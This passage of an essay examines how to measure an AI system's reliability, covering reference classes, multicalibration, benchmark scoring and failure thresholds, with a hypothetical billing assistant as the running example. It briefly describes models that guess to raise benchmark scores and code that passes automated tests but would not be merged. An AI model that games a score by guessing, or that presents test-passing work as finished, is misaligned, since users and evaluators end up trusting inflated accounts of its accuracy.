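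In this version, the raw counts show that Alfred paid, although none of the percentages does. Nine Boy Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must have been both, and that can only be Alfred. Real records rarely allow this kind of deduction, but the example is a reason to keep the counts behind a set of failure rates and not just the rates.

"Suitable statistics" is also vague. Bacchus and colleagues consider counting any interval narrower than 0% to 100% as suitable. Taken literally, this would make the customer prefer a narrow class whose failure rate is known only to lie between 1% and 99% to a slightly wider class whose rate is known precisely.

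Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main definitions of probability all face this problem, although many people think it affects only frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. A probability defined as the share of equally possible outcomes depends on how we divide up the outcomes, and one defined as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result depends on how we describe the set-up. Some theories avoid the problem, such as the view that any consistent set of personal confidence levels is acceptable, but Hájek objects that they don't make clear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions.

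Hájek distinguishes the metaphysical problem of what the probability of a single event is from the epistemological problem of which conditional probability should guide belief and action. He thinks the first disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. The probability of failure is 2.28% given a household task and 20% given a household tax question, and there is no further, unconditional probability, so the two figures don't conflict. Hájek concedes that the second problem remains. A company can therefore publish several failure rates without contradicting itself, provided it states the class for each, but its customers still have to choose which rate to rely on.

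### Track records and tendencies

The class might include only tasks that have taken place, or also tasks that could take place. Goldman thought our ordinary idea of justification was vague on this point. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, disagreed. He argued that reliability is a propensity, a matter of how something would perform, so a thermometer fresh off the assembly line may be perfectly reliable. Counting successes is the most direct way to find out how reliable something is, but the count doesn't make it reliable. On this view, the billing assistant already has a failure rate the day before launch, and a single success doesn't make a process that happens only once 100% reliable.

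Reliability must be counted over a suitable range of cases, for which Alston gives three conditions. The cases must be numerous, and more so where the subject varies a lot, which is why opinion polls need larger samples than measurements of atomic weight. They must be varied enough to rule out other explanations of the result, so a test of arithmetic shouldn't contain only easy sums. They must also be of the sort we typically encounter, so a thermometer can be reliable even if it would give a wrong reading on the sun. Alston admits that "typical" has no sharp boundary and that technology or culture can change what counts as typical, but he thinks this degree of vagueness suits the concept.

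### Counting over similar cases

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman gives a different account of the range. His main example is AI, but he means the account to cover every way of forming beliefs. Suppose someone accepts an image classifier's label for a picture she can't see. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time when its developers tested it on data they had set aside, but it would do terribly over all possible inputs. Many possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless, and most classifiers can't answer "nothing". Tiny changes to a photo of a yellow bus can also produce the label "ostrich".

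A classifier can still fail when the cases are limited to realistic pictures. Alcorn and colleagues rotated vehicles into many poses and found that a classifier got 97% of the possible poses wrong, for example by labeling an overturned school bus a snowplow. A model can also fail because the world changes. Software that had predicted product demand accurately before the Covid-19 pandemic failed when shoppers suddenly wanted hand gel and face masks.

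Buijsman nevertheless thinks people can obviously get justified beliefs from such systems, because the systems are highly accurate on many of the inputs people actually give them. If justification requires reliability, and the systems are unreliable over the full range of possible inputs, then reliability must be measured over a smaller range. He considers keeping the full range and defining the process more narrowly, but most rules for picking process types select the broad type, and Beebe's statistical rule fails.

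Buijsman limits the range of cases by content and by input. He limits it by content because a classifier can be good at recognizing some things and bad at others. Wong and colleagues found that common image models recognize teapots and hammers well but screens and printers badly. To assess the label "hammer", Buijsman would count the pictures that the model labels "hammer" and the pictures of hammers that it misses.

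Suppose 40 test customers ask the billing assistant whether they owe tax on a purchase, and it gets eight answers wrong. It tells seven of the 15 who owe tax that they owe nothing, and one of the 25 who owe nothing that she owes tax. For the content "no tax due", Buijsman's range contains the 31 customers who received that reply and the one who should have but didn't, so the failure rate is 8 in 32, or 25%. A customer who has just read "no tax due" may care more about the failure rate among those who received that reply, which is 7 in 31, or 23%, since she can't be the customer who received the opposite reply. The company also needs to know how well the assistant identifies people who owe nothing, and for that it has to count the missed cases.

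For inputs, Buijsman suggests a measure of distance and gives an example from earlier research. Describe each input by a list of features, and write $x_k$ for the value of feature $k$. The distance between two inputs is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{m_k},$$

where $m_k$ is the median amount by which people's values for that feature differ from the middle value. Dividing by $m_k$ stops a feature such as income from swamping a feature such as age merely because its numbers are larger. If purchase prices typically lie 40 euros from the median price and accounts lie ten months from the median age, then two tax questions that differ by 80 euros and five months are 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 apart. Only plausible changes count. When assessing a classifier on a face, we include somewhat different faces but not one with a third eye.

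This range ignores how often each input turns up, whereas an operational profile weights inputs by frequency. The company wants to know how many complaints to expect from households, so it should use the operational profile. The range is more useful to a customer with a rare question, who gains nothing from the assistant's success on thousands of balance questions.

Buijsman's measure leaves much of the reference class problem unsolved. Someone still has to choose the features, which is harder for a paragraph of text than for a loan application, and the greatest distance at which two cases count as similar. Buijsman says only that this distance should be reasonably large but not too large, and that nobody should choose it by looking at where the process succeeds.

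### Why not count normal circumstances?

A simpler idea would be to count the circumstances that are normal for the process. On Peter Graham's theory, for example, a process has to be reliable in the circumstances in which it acquired its function, through evolution or learning. Young birds that identify their parents by a red spot on the beak do so reliably in the nest, even though a piece of painted cardboard would fool them.

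For an AI model, the circumstances of learning are the training data, and Buijsman objects that these often leave out cases everyone would call normal. Image models have mistaken stop signs with a few strips of tape on them for speed limit signs, and it makes more sense to blame the training data than to call the signs abnormal. He also considers the circumstances the designers had in mind, but designers can be too ambitious or too modest about what a model can handle. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, handled many tasks its makers probably hadn't planned for, and this seems no reason to distrust it on them.

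The everyday sense of "normal" also fails to pick out the right range of cases. Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs that classify gender from photographs. All the faces were normal, but accuracy was around 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for women with darker skin. An average over normal faces would therefore understate a program's reliability for a white man and overstate it for a woman with darker skin. Counting reliability over faces similar to the one being classified would distinguish the two cases.

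### Fake barns and stretches of time

David Henderson and Terence Horgan devised two examples that count against measuring reliability over any local range of situations. Athena and Fortuna are driving through a region full of barn façades that look like real barns from the road. Athena has long experience of barns and mistakes the façades for barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, so she believes that every yellow building is a barn, and by coincidence all the yellow buildings in this region are barns. Fortuna identifies barns more reliably in this region, but Athena's beliefs seem to be the justified ones. Henderson and Horgan conclude that a process must be reliable across a wide range of possible worlds to justify beliefs.

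Buijsman replies that Fortuna is reliable only by accident. He adds the condition that reliability over the range must be non-accidental, as it is when training or natural selection has adjusted a process to its surroundings. His range also isn't geographical, so it may include barns of other colors, which Fortuna would miss. He concedes that if Athena's region is so large and varied that façades fill the whole range of similar cases, her beliefs are unjustified, though she isn't to blame for them. He leaves a full account of "non-accidental" to future work. This is a serious gap because the condition has to separate luck from skill in Fortuna's case, and training alone can't do that. A model can learn a coincidence in its training data, just as Fortuna learned one from her barn.

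Buijsman also sets aside the question of time, which Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, considers a separate problem for any theory based on performance. Suppose an assistant fails on 30% of tax questions in its first year and on 10% of an equal number in its second, because a change in the law brought the rules into line with its documents. Its failure rate is 20% over the whole record but 10% if only recent replies count. Someone who requires a good record at every point since launch would still object to the first year's failures. Frise also describes accounts that judge the record at one special date or over one fixed period, and finds no principled reason to prefer any of these five accounts.

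One of his objections concerns borderline cases. If a process is reliable only when its record reaches a certain level, a single belief can move the record across that level and change the status of every belief the process produces. Similarly, in the billing tests, if the company accepts a failure rate of up to 20% on tax, the assistant passes with 8 failures in 40 tests but not with 9. This is awkward for a theory of justification, but less so for an assessor, who can report the rates of 20% and 22.5% and explain that 40 tests are too few to distinguish them. On Alston's reading, the ninth failure changes our evidence about the assistant but not its reliability. Frise worries that if performance doesn't settle reliability, it is unclear how to test for it. Alston's suitable range is a partial answer, and an assessor can extend it to cover time by treating the date as another respect in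 which cases may be similar.

### Being right in nearby cases

Some philosophers think a high success rate is not enough, whatever range of cases it covers. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) describes a model that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its positive and negative examples came from different collections, and the model relied partly on a difference between them in the amount of space above patients' shoulders. Even if such a model were right most of the time in a hospital, its answers would depend on how patients stood. A program that never detects a disease would also be right 98% of the time if 2% of patients had it.

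Vandenburgh argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that knowledge requires safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is still true in nearby possible situations where the person holds it. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at exactly 8:14 has a true belief, but it isn't safe, because she would have believed the same thing if she had looked ten minutes later, when it would have been false.

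This demand is stronger than a high frequency of correct outputs because the assistant must also judge correctly when the facts change slightly. Suppose tax is due on purchases above 150 euros, and the assistant correctly tells a customer that she owes nothing on a purchase of 140 euros. If it would have given the same reply at 160 euros, she was lucky that the reply was correct. An evaluator can test for this by changing the facts in small steps and checking whether the replies change where they should. Such tests are useful even to someone who rejects Vandenburgh's standard, because they can expose a shortcut before it raises the failure rate. The standard seems too strict as a condition on all trust, since a customer may sensibly rely on a reply that is very probably right when little depends on it. It also brings back the problem of range, because someone has to decide which situations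 count as nearby.

### Narrow classes and small samples

Narrowing the class leaves fewer tests from which to estimate its failure rate. Suppose the company runs 2,000 tests that match the household mix. About 1,600 concern balances, 360 concern disputed charges and only 40 concern tax. The 95% intervals in the table below come from a method whose intervals contain the true failure rate at least 95% of the time.

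| Class of household tasks | Tests | Failures | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 2,000 | 46 | 2.3% | 1.7% to 3.1% |
| Cross-border tax | 40 | 8 | 20% | 9% to 36% |
| Tax on digital purchases | 5 | 2 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| This customer's exact question | 0 | – | – | – |

The company would need roughly 250 tax questions to bring the tax estimate to within about five percentage points either way. If its tests followed the household mix, it would have to run more than 12,000 of them to include that many tax questions, although it could write extra tax questions instead.

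An estimate from a wide class can be wrong because the wide class differs from the case at hand, and an estimate from a narrow class because chance has more effect in a small sample. Write $f$ for the true failure rate on the kind of question the customer asked, $g$ for the true rate in the class the assessor uses, and $n$ for the number of tests in that class. The typical size of the error is

$$\sqrt{(g-f)^2+\frac{g(1-g)}{n}} .$$

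For a tax question, estimating from all household tasks gives an error of about 18 points, nearly all of it from using the wrong class. Estimating from the 40 tax questions gives an error of about six points, all of it from chance. If the customer bought something digital, and the true rate for such questions is 25%, the 40 tax questions give an error of about eight points and the five digital ones give about 19, so the wider class is more accurate here. The company would need about 29 digital questions for the narrower class to be as accurate.

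In practice the assessor doesn't know $f$ and has to use knowledge of the subject and whatever data exist to judge how much the classes differ. Statisticians can also combine the two estimates by partial pooling, which gives a narrow class's estimate more weight as data for that class accumulate.

### Multicalibration

Computer scientists have found a way to use many classes without choosing one. Suppose the company builds a monitor that attaches a predicted probability of failure to each reply, and the monitor predicts 2.28% for every household task. These predictions are right on average over all household tasks but almost 18 points too low for tax. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the predictions to be right on average in every class on a list, even where the classes overlap. Write $p(x)$ for the prediction on task $x$, and let $y(x)$ be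 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. In Roth and Tolbert's version, every class $S$ on the list must satisfy

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[p(x)\mid x\in S]-\mathbb{E}[y(x)\mid x\in S]\,\bigr|\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tasks in the class and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

The method finds a class where the predictions are off by more than $\varepsilon$, shifts them towards the observed rate, and repeats. Each shift lowers the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Since the score can't fall below zero, the process has to end. Including many classes requires little extra data, but including a rare one requires a lot, so the shortage of tax questions remains a problem with multicalibration.

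Roth and Tolbert use this method to argue that the reference class problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. If two monitors fit all the listed classes equally well but often disagree by more than $\varepsilon$, the tasks on which they disagree this much can be split into those where the first monitor's prediction is higher and those where it is lower. At least one of these two groups must be large. The monitors' average predictions in that group differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so at least one monitor must miss the observed failure rate by more than $\varepsilon/2$. The group can then be used as a new class on which to correct that monitor. Repeating this soon produces two monitors that rarely disagree by much and are at least as accurate as before. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, agreement to within 5 points on 95% of cases takes up to about 34,000 cases, by a formula that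 leaves out constant factors.

This still allows monitors to disagree about rare tasks. Cross-border tax makes up 2% of household requests, so two monitors could agree on 95% of household tasks and disagree about every tax question. To prevent this, the company would have to demand closer agreement or treat tax separately. Roth and Tolbert also accept that their method does not solve the problem for a single case.

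Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges people who use calibration to show that risk scores are fair. They argue that a score calibrated within racial groups means the same thing for people of every race. Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The score is calibrated for race and for age, but this tells us what Emily's 8 means only if race or age is the right class for her. Calibration thus presupposes an answer to the reference class problem. Hu adds that multicalibration helps only to the extent that its list of classes comes closer to that answer. No list can include every class unless the predictor is perfect, because we can always define the class of people it got wrong.

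Hu is right about what a score means for one person, but a company deciding how to run a service needs less from its scores. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) shows that people can foresee how well a policy will turn out if their predictions are calibrated on sets of events that matter equally to the person deciding. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3, so the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 25%. To foresee the total loss from this policy, we need forecasts that are right on average over the days with a forecast above 25% and over the days with a forecast below it, but they don't have to be right for Tuesdays in particular. Höltgen considers multicalibration not much better than predicting the average for each group of cases, with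 someone choosing in advance which groups get their own prediction.

### Choosing a usable class

The assessor has to choose the class of cases and, as when defining the process, should do so before seeing the results or else check the class on new tasks. Dropping the five digital purchases from the 40 tax tests afterwards would cut the failure rate from 20% to 17%. Searching for classes where the model does badly carries the opposite risk of finding a problem that isn't there. If an engineer tries 20 irrelevant ways of dividing the tests, at least one will probably look important at the usual 5% significance level by chance.

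The class also has to be recognizable when someone uses the output. Replies based on an outdated policy document may fail very often, and the company should investigate them. But it can't use the failure rate for that class to warn a customer unless the software checks the document's date before replying. "Questions about cross-border tax" is a better class for a warning because both the customer and the software can recognize such a question.

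The number of tests needed depends on what the company might do with the results. If it would send a human clerk any type of question the model gets wrong more than 10% of the time, the interval of 9% to 36% for tax questions is almost enough to justify sending those to a clerk. The interval for digital purchases, 5% to 85%, is too wide to support a decision, so the company should rely on the general tax figure until it has more data.

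A division is worth making if it changes this decision. Separating tax questions from balance questions changes who answers them. If the assistant failed on 0.8% of balance questions in one country and 1.2% in another, the difference might be real, but the company would let the assistant answer in both. A customer may need a division that the company doesn't, for instance if she would pay an accountant to check the kind of reply that is wrong one time in five.

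Two classes can pass all these tests and still give different figures, as tax questions and new customers do in this example. The company can then write 100 tax questions for test accounts opened last month and count how many the assistant gets wrong. Nobody could do this in the rodeo example because there was only one Canadian Boy Scout.

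## Deciding what counts as a failure and how much reliability is enough

Once the company has chosen the process and the cases, someone has to mark each outcome as a success or a failure. This is hard when, for example, the assistant explains a disputed charge correctly but leaves out the deadline for appealing, or passes the customer to a clerk who will call tomorrow. The company's rule for such outcomes can change which of two models looks more reliable. The company then has to decide what failure rate is low enough, which depends on how much a right answer helps and how much a wrong one hurts.

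### Severity and unfinished tasks

Zhao gives a customer-support example much like the billing assistant. A conversation about a disputed charge can end when the customer gets an adequate answer, is referred to a human, or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a length limit. The assessor has to decide beforehand which of these endings count as failures. Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers on 6% of disputed charges and refers another 10% to a clerk. The failure rate is 6% for customers who consider a referral acceptable and 16% for those who don't. Customers who leave without saying anything are harder to classify, since some have given up and others have got the help they needed.

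Users also disagree about quality. A balance is objectively correct or incorrect, but whether a reply is too blunt depends partly on the reader. Zhao warns that the people a company recruits to judge replies may have different preferences from its customers, so the assessor should describe both groups.

Failures also differ in severity. In Zhao's example, failures of severity 3 or higher might include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account information, and a false report that a dispute is resolved. The company accepts a version of the service only if tests show with 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below 2.5%. The 2.5% figure is illustrative. Because the rule covers only serious failures, the company can track awkward phrasing separately, with a looser limit.

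An assessor could instead give each failure a severity score and report the average. This uses more information, but it lets many minor failures count as much as a few serious ones. If an awkward phrase scores 1 and a privacy leak scores 4, 40 awkward phrases count the same as 10 leaks. Few customers would consider these equally bad, so the company should also publish the rate for each class of failure.

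### Partly right answers

An answer can meet some requirements and miss others. GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the company Surge AI, tests how well models answer questions about long professional documents. Its graders check 1,275 criteria across 100 documents, and a task counts toward the main score only if the response meets every criterion. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. A model can score this low while meeting most of the criteria. For example, if each task had 13 criteria and a model met each one independently 92% of the time, it would meet all 13 on only about a third of tasks.

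All-or-nothing scoring makes sense if one mistake spoils the whole output, as when a tax return has one wrong entry, but it is too harsh if the reader can still use the correct parts. A list of criteria can be too lenient if it omits the error that matters most. On a legal-work benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis therefore gives no credit for a document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented claim that matters to the case.

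Omissions are easy to overlook because every sentence in the reply may be true. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes a 14-point drop between two versions of OpenAI's Sol model on a test of questions about software. The newer version was more likely to leave out key facts. For disputed charges, the billing company could require each reply to include the correct amount, the reason for the charge and the deadline for appealing. It could count a reply without the deadline as a failure because the customer may lose her right to appeal.

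### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would merge

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged one set of outputs by two standards. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year, 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed all the tests that human developers had written for 38% of the tasks. METR then reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would when deciding whether to add it to the project, and found that none of it was ready. Even the code that passed had problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and untidy style, which METR estimated would take an average of 20 to 30 minutes per task to fix. The failure rate was therefore 62% when judged by the developers' tests and 100% when judged by METR's review.

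That study covered only eighteen tasks, but a larger follow-up in March 2026 had a similar result. METR asked maintainers to review code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the submissions that passed the benchmark's automated tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted, so METR adjusted its estimate to account for noise in their judgments. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

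Some newer benchmarks use the stricter standard from the start. FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, measures whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 51% on version 1.1 in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The stricter standard is more relevant for someone who has to maintain the code for years, while passing the tests may be enough for someone who needs a script to run once.

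### Abstaining and guessing

If a test gives no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing can only raise a model's score. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that nearly all major tests had encouraged guessing in this way, and introduced one that penalizes wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software.

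The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is in effect a guessing rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page on the current version of the test, defines it as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}} .$$

In November 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

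The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so a guessing rate of 50% doesn't mean half of the model's answers are wrong. The table below shows rounded shares of all questions. They follow from the guessing rates and two other figures that Artificial Analysis publishes: the share of right answers and a net score (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Guessing rate |
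|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

If anything other than a right answer counts as a failure, Opus has the lowest failure rate at 35%, followed by Carbon at 42% and Argon at 52%. If only wrong answers count as failures, the order reverses, with Argon at 2%, Carbon at 5% and Opus at 17%. Someone who already has a definite answer needs to know the share of definite answers that are wrong, which is about 21% for Opus, 7% for Carbon and 4% for Argon.

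A model can have a high guessing rate and still give few wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. That is a smaller share than Opus got wrong, but it makes up 57% of the questions Fable didn't get right. The guessing rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because the formula counts them as right answers.

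Companies measure hallucination in different ways. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI first listed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% later the same day. Artificial Analysis measured about 50% for the same model. These figures come from different tests, and a reader can't compare them without knowing which questions each test used and what each rate is a percentage of.

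Even with one test, someone has to decide how much an abstention is worth. In September, on an older set of questions, Argon got 50% right with a guessing rate of 15%, and GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. Astra was therefore wrong on about 19% of all questions and Argon on 7.5%, yet Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives them almost equal net scores, 43 and 42, because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. In its overall index of model intelligence, Artificial Analysis (2026) instead gives the share of right answers a weight of 10% and avoiding guesses a weight of 5%. A billing customer should use weights that match what right and wrong answers are worth to her.

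### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that a right answer from the assistant saves a household customer €4 worth of time compared with calling the company, and that a wrong one leaves her €76 worse off than if she had called. Write $b$ for the saving, $c$ for the cost (in the earlier discussion of readers, $c$ was the chance of catching an error) and $f$ for the failure rate. On average, using the assistant pays if

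$$(1-f)\,b-f\,c>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad f<\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold. For households it is 4/(4 + 76), or 5%. If a wrong answer costs a business €196 and a right one still saves €4, the business threshold is 4/200, or 2%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of cost to saving, so multiplying both amounts by ten would not change it.

The average gain per task is $b-f(b+c)$, which gives the following results for the billing assistant.

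| Kind of request | Failure rate | Average gain per household task | Average gain per business task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance question | 1% | +€3.20 | +€2.00 |
| Disputed charge | 6% | −€0.80 | −€8.00 |
| Cross-border tax | 20% | −€12.00 | −€36.00 |
| **All tasks** | **2.28% or 8.7%** | **+€2.18** | **−€13.40** |

The household service passes overall (2.28% is below 5%), but only because the gains on balance questions outweigh the losses on everything else. Disputed charges fail at 6%, and tax questions fail by a wide margin. If the company sent both kinds of question to a clerk at no extra cost to the customer, the average gain over all household tasks would rise from €2.18 to €2.56, although the assistant would answer only 80% of them. For businesses, only balance questions pass, and limiting the assistant to those questions turns an average loss of €13.40 into a gain of €0.60.

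The table uses the same saving and cost for every kind of request, but a right answer about tax may save an accountant's fee. At a 20% failure rate, the assistant is worth using for tax if a wrong answer costs less than four times what a right one saves.

Referring a customer to a clerk also wastes the effort she spent typing her question. If that effort is worth $a$, the assistant should answer whenever $f$ is below $(a+b)/(b+c)$. With $a$ at €1, the household threshold rises from 5% to 6.25%, and disputed charges narrowly pass. The company should be cautious about a pass or a fail by one percentage point, because its figures for savings and costs are unlikely to be that accurate.

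The same reasoning determines when a model should abstain. If its stated confidence is well calibrated and a referral costs nothing, it should answer a household only when it is at least 95% confident, and a business only when it is at least 98% confident. We can also use this reasoning to choose between cautious models and models that guess. A net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones weights $b$ and $c$ equally, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Opus scores 48 on this measure and Argon scores 46. But with the household values and no cost for abstaining, the test results in the table above would give Argon an average gain of about 30 cents per question and Opus an average loss of more than €10. These factual questions are much harder than most billing questions, so the amounts don't predict how either model would do as a billing assistant, but they show how strongly the choice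 depends on the cost of a wrong answer.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses one average cost for all failures, so the company has to recalculate the threshold whenever the mix of failures changes. Suppose nine in ten household failures cost €10 and the tenth costs €670, which averages €76. If the company eliminated only the expensive failures, the failure rate on disputed charges would fall from 6% to 5.4%, still above the 5% threshold. But the average cost of a failure would now be €10, which would raise the threshold to 4/14, or 29%, and the assistant would pass.

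It also matters who pays for a wrong answer. The company saves a clerk's time whenever a customer doesn't call, even when the reason is that she believes a wrong answer. If she bears the whole €76, a company that counted only its own savings and costs could find almost any failure rate acceptable. Adding up everyone's gains and losses is better, but it can still hide unfairness. In the household figures, customers with balance questions gain while those with tax questions lose €12 on average, and the first group doesn't compensate the second.

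Some harms can't be undone, but in an average, enough small savings can offset them. A business might survive a hundred losses of €196 over several years but go bankrupt from a single loss of €19,600. An assessor can set a separate limit for such failures, as Zhao does for severity 3 and above.

Finally, the formula doesn't account for how failures cluster. If the assistant answers 1,000 balance questions a day, a failure rate of 1% could mean about ten failures every day, or 1,000 failures on one day in a hundred. The second is probably worse, because the company can correct ten accounts a day but may need weeks to correct a thousand, and customers' costs grow while they wait.

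### Whether stakes change how reliable a process is

An assistant that failed on 3% of tasks would meet the household threshold of 5% but not the business threshold of 2%. We could say that it is reliable for households but not for businesses, or that it is equally reliable for both but only households should use it. A similar disagreement among philosophers about knowledge began with an example by Keith DeRose.

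A man drives past his bank on a Friday, sees long lines, and decides to deposit his check on Saturday because he remembers that the bank is open then. If little depends on the check, it seems right to say that he knows the bank will be open. But if a late deposit would be disastrous, and his wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours, it seems right to say that he doesn't know, even though his memory is just as good.

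DeRose explained this with contextualism, the view that the standard for "knows" depends on the conversation. On this view, both remarks about the man can be true. The standard for "tall" similarly differs between children and basketball players. Heller's proposal that context picks out the relevant process type applies the same idea to "reliable".

Jason Stanley argued that whether a person knows something depends partly on that person's own practical situation. Philosophers call views of this kind pragmatic encroachment. The two theories can have different implications when the speaker and the subject have different stakes. Suppose a clerk with nothing to lose says that a business customer knows she owes no tax, and the customer faces a large fine if she is wrong. The clerk's remark may be true on DeRose's view, because the clerk's conversation sets a low standard, but false on Stanley's,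 because of the fine.

Purists hold that stakes have no bearing on knowledge or justification, which depend only on factors connected with truth, such as evidence and the reliability of the process. The main argument against them is that knowing something seems to be a sufficient basis for acting on it. It sounds odd to say that the customer knows she owes nothing but shouldn't act on it. Purists answer that it is just as odd to say, as their opponents must, that she could lose her knowledge when the government raises the fine and regain it by buying insurance. They can explain the bank case by saying that high stakes make the man less confident, or make it irresponsible for him to claim knowledge without checking. The intuition behind the case is also less common than philosophers once assumed. When David Rose and colleagues tested similar cases on ordinary people in several countries in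 2019, the stakes made little difference to whether people said that someone knew.

Schmidt and Blatt extend pragmatic encroachment to computer systems. They object that computational reliabilism lacks a threshold for how often a process has to be right to count as reliable. Being right more often than wrong is a minimum, and it is far too low for many purposes. Schmidt and Blatt use the bank cases to argue that the required rate rises with the moral stakes, so a medical diagnosis or a radiation map needs a much higher rate than a trivial use. They add that anyone vouching for a system needs to give a fuller justification when more is at stake. An assessor may also need separate limits for different errors and social groups. On a radiation map, for example, marking a dangerous room as safe is usually worse than marking a safe room as dangerous.

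Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that their conclusion depends on rejecting purism. A purist can reply that higher stakes change what someone should do without changing how reliable the process is. A larger fine, for example, doesn't make the assistant give wrong answers more often. The threshold formula already explains why a business should be more careful than a household, without a special theory of justification. Purists can also point out that justification comes in degrees on Goldman's view, so a theory of justified belief may not need a cutoff.

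The purist's way of speaking is more useful for measurement. If the company publishes a failure rate of 3%, each customer can compare it with her own threshold, but she learns little from the word "reliable" if its meaning depends on stakes that someone else has assumed. Schmidt and Blatt are right, though, that anyone who calls a system simply "reliable" has assumed a threshold, and should say what it is and whose stakes it reflects. Both sides would advise the business customer not to rely on an assistant that fails on 3% of tasks, but they disagree about whether she would be justified in believing its answer.

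### Inductive risk

Stakes can also influence the measurement itself. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. He thought the decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be, so we should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

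Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. By the same reasoning, an assessor could report the assistant's failure rate with its uncertainty and let customers set the threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct.

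Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgments enter even earlier, when scientists record their data. Her example was research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed tumors. Counting the borderline slides as cancerous could overstate dioxin's danger and lead to needlessly strict regulation, while counting them as harmless could leave people unprotected.

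Assessors of AI outputs face the same choice with partly right answers. Of the 2,000 household tests, 46 (2.3%) were failures. Suppose reviewers couldn't agree about another 60 replies, perhaps because each gave the right amount but explained it confusingly. Counting these as failures raises the rate to 5.3%, which is above the household threshold. The company can partly follow Jeffrey's advice by publishing both figures and describing the disputed replies. It can't avoid judgment completely, because someone had to decide which replies were doubtful enough to include in the 60.

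Once the company sets its rule for borderline replies, the number of failures is a matter of fact, so these judgments don't make the failure rate arbitrary. The company should set this rule in advance too, because otherwise it may decide doubtful cases in its own favor. A purist about justification can accept all of this, since it concerns how people choose and apply a standard.

### When high-stakes use needs more than reliability

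However low a model's failure rate is, it may not be enough to justify using the model for some decisions about people. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that a reliable model can justify a belief even if nobody understands how the model works. They argue that using the model to make serious decisions about people also requires moral justification. Those affected must be able to contest the decision, and someone must be accountable for it.

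Smart and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants and prisoners on their risk of committing another crime. The scores may accurately predict how many people in a large group will be arrested again. But a prisoner who gets a longer sentence partly because of the score can't present new circumstances to the program or argue with it. The group's rate also doesn't explain why this particular person would reoffend. Smart and colleagues therefore want institutions to add human procedures for challenging such models' outputs and for holding designers and users responsible.

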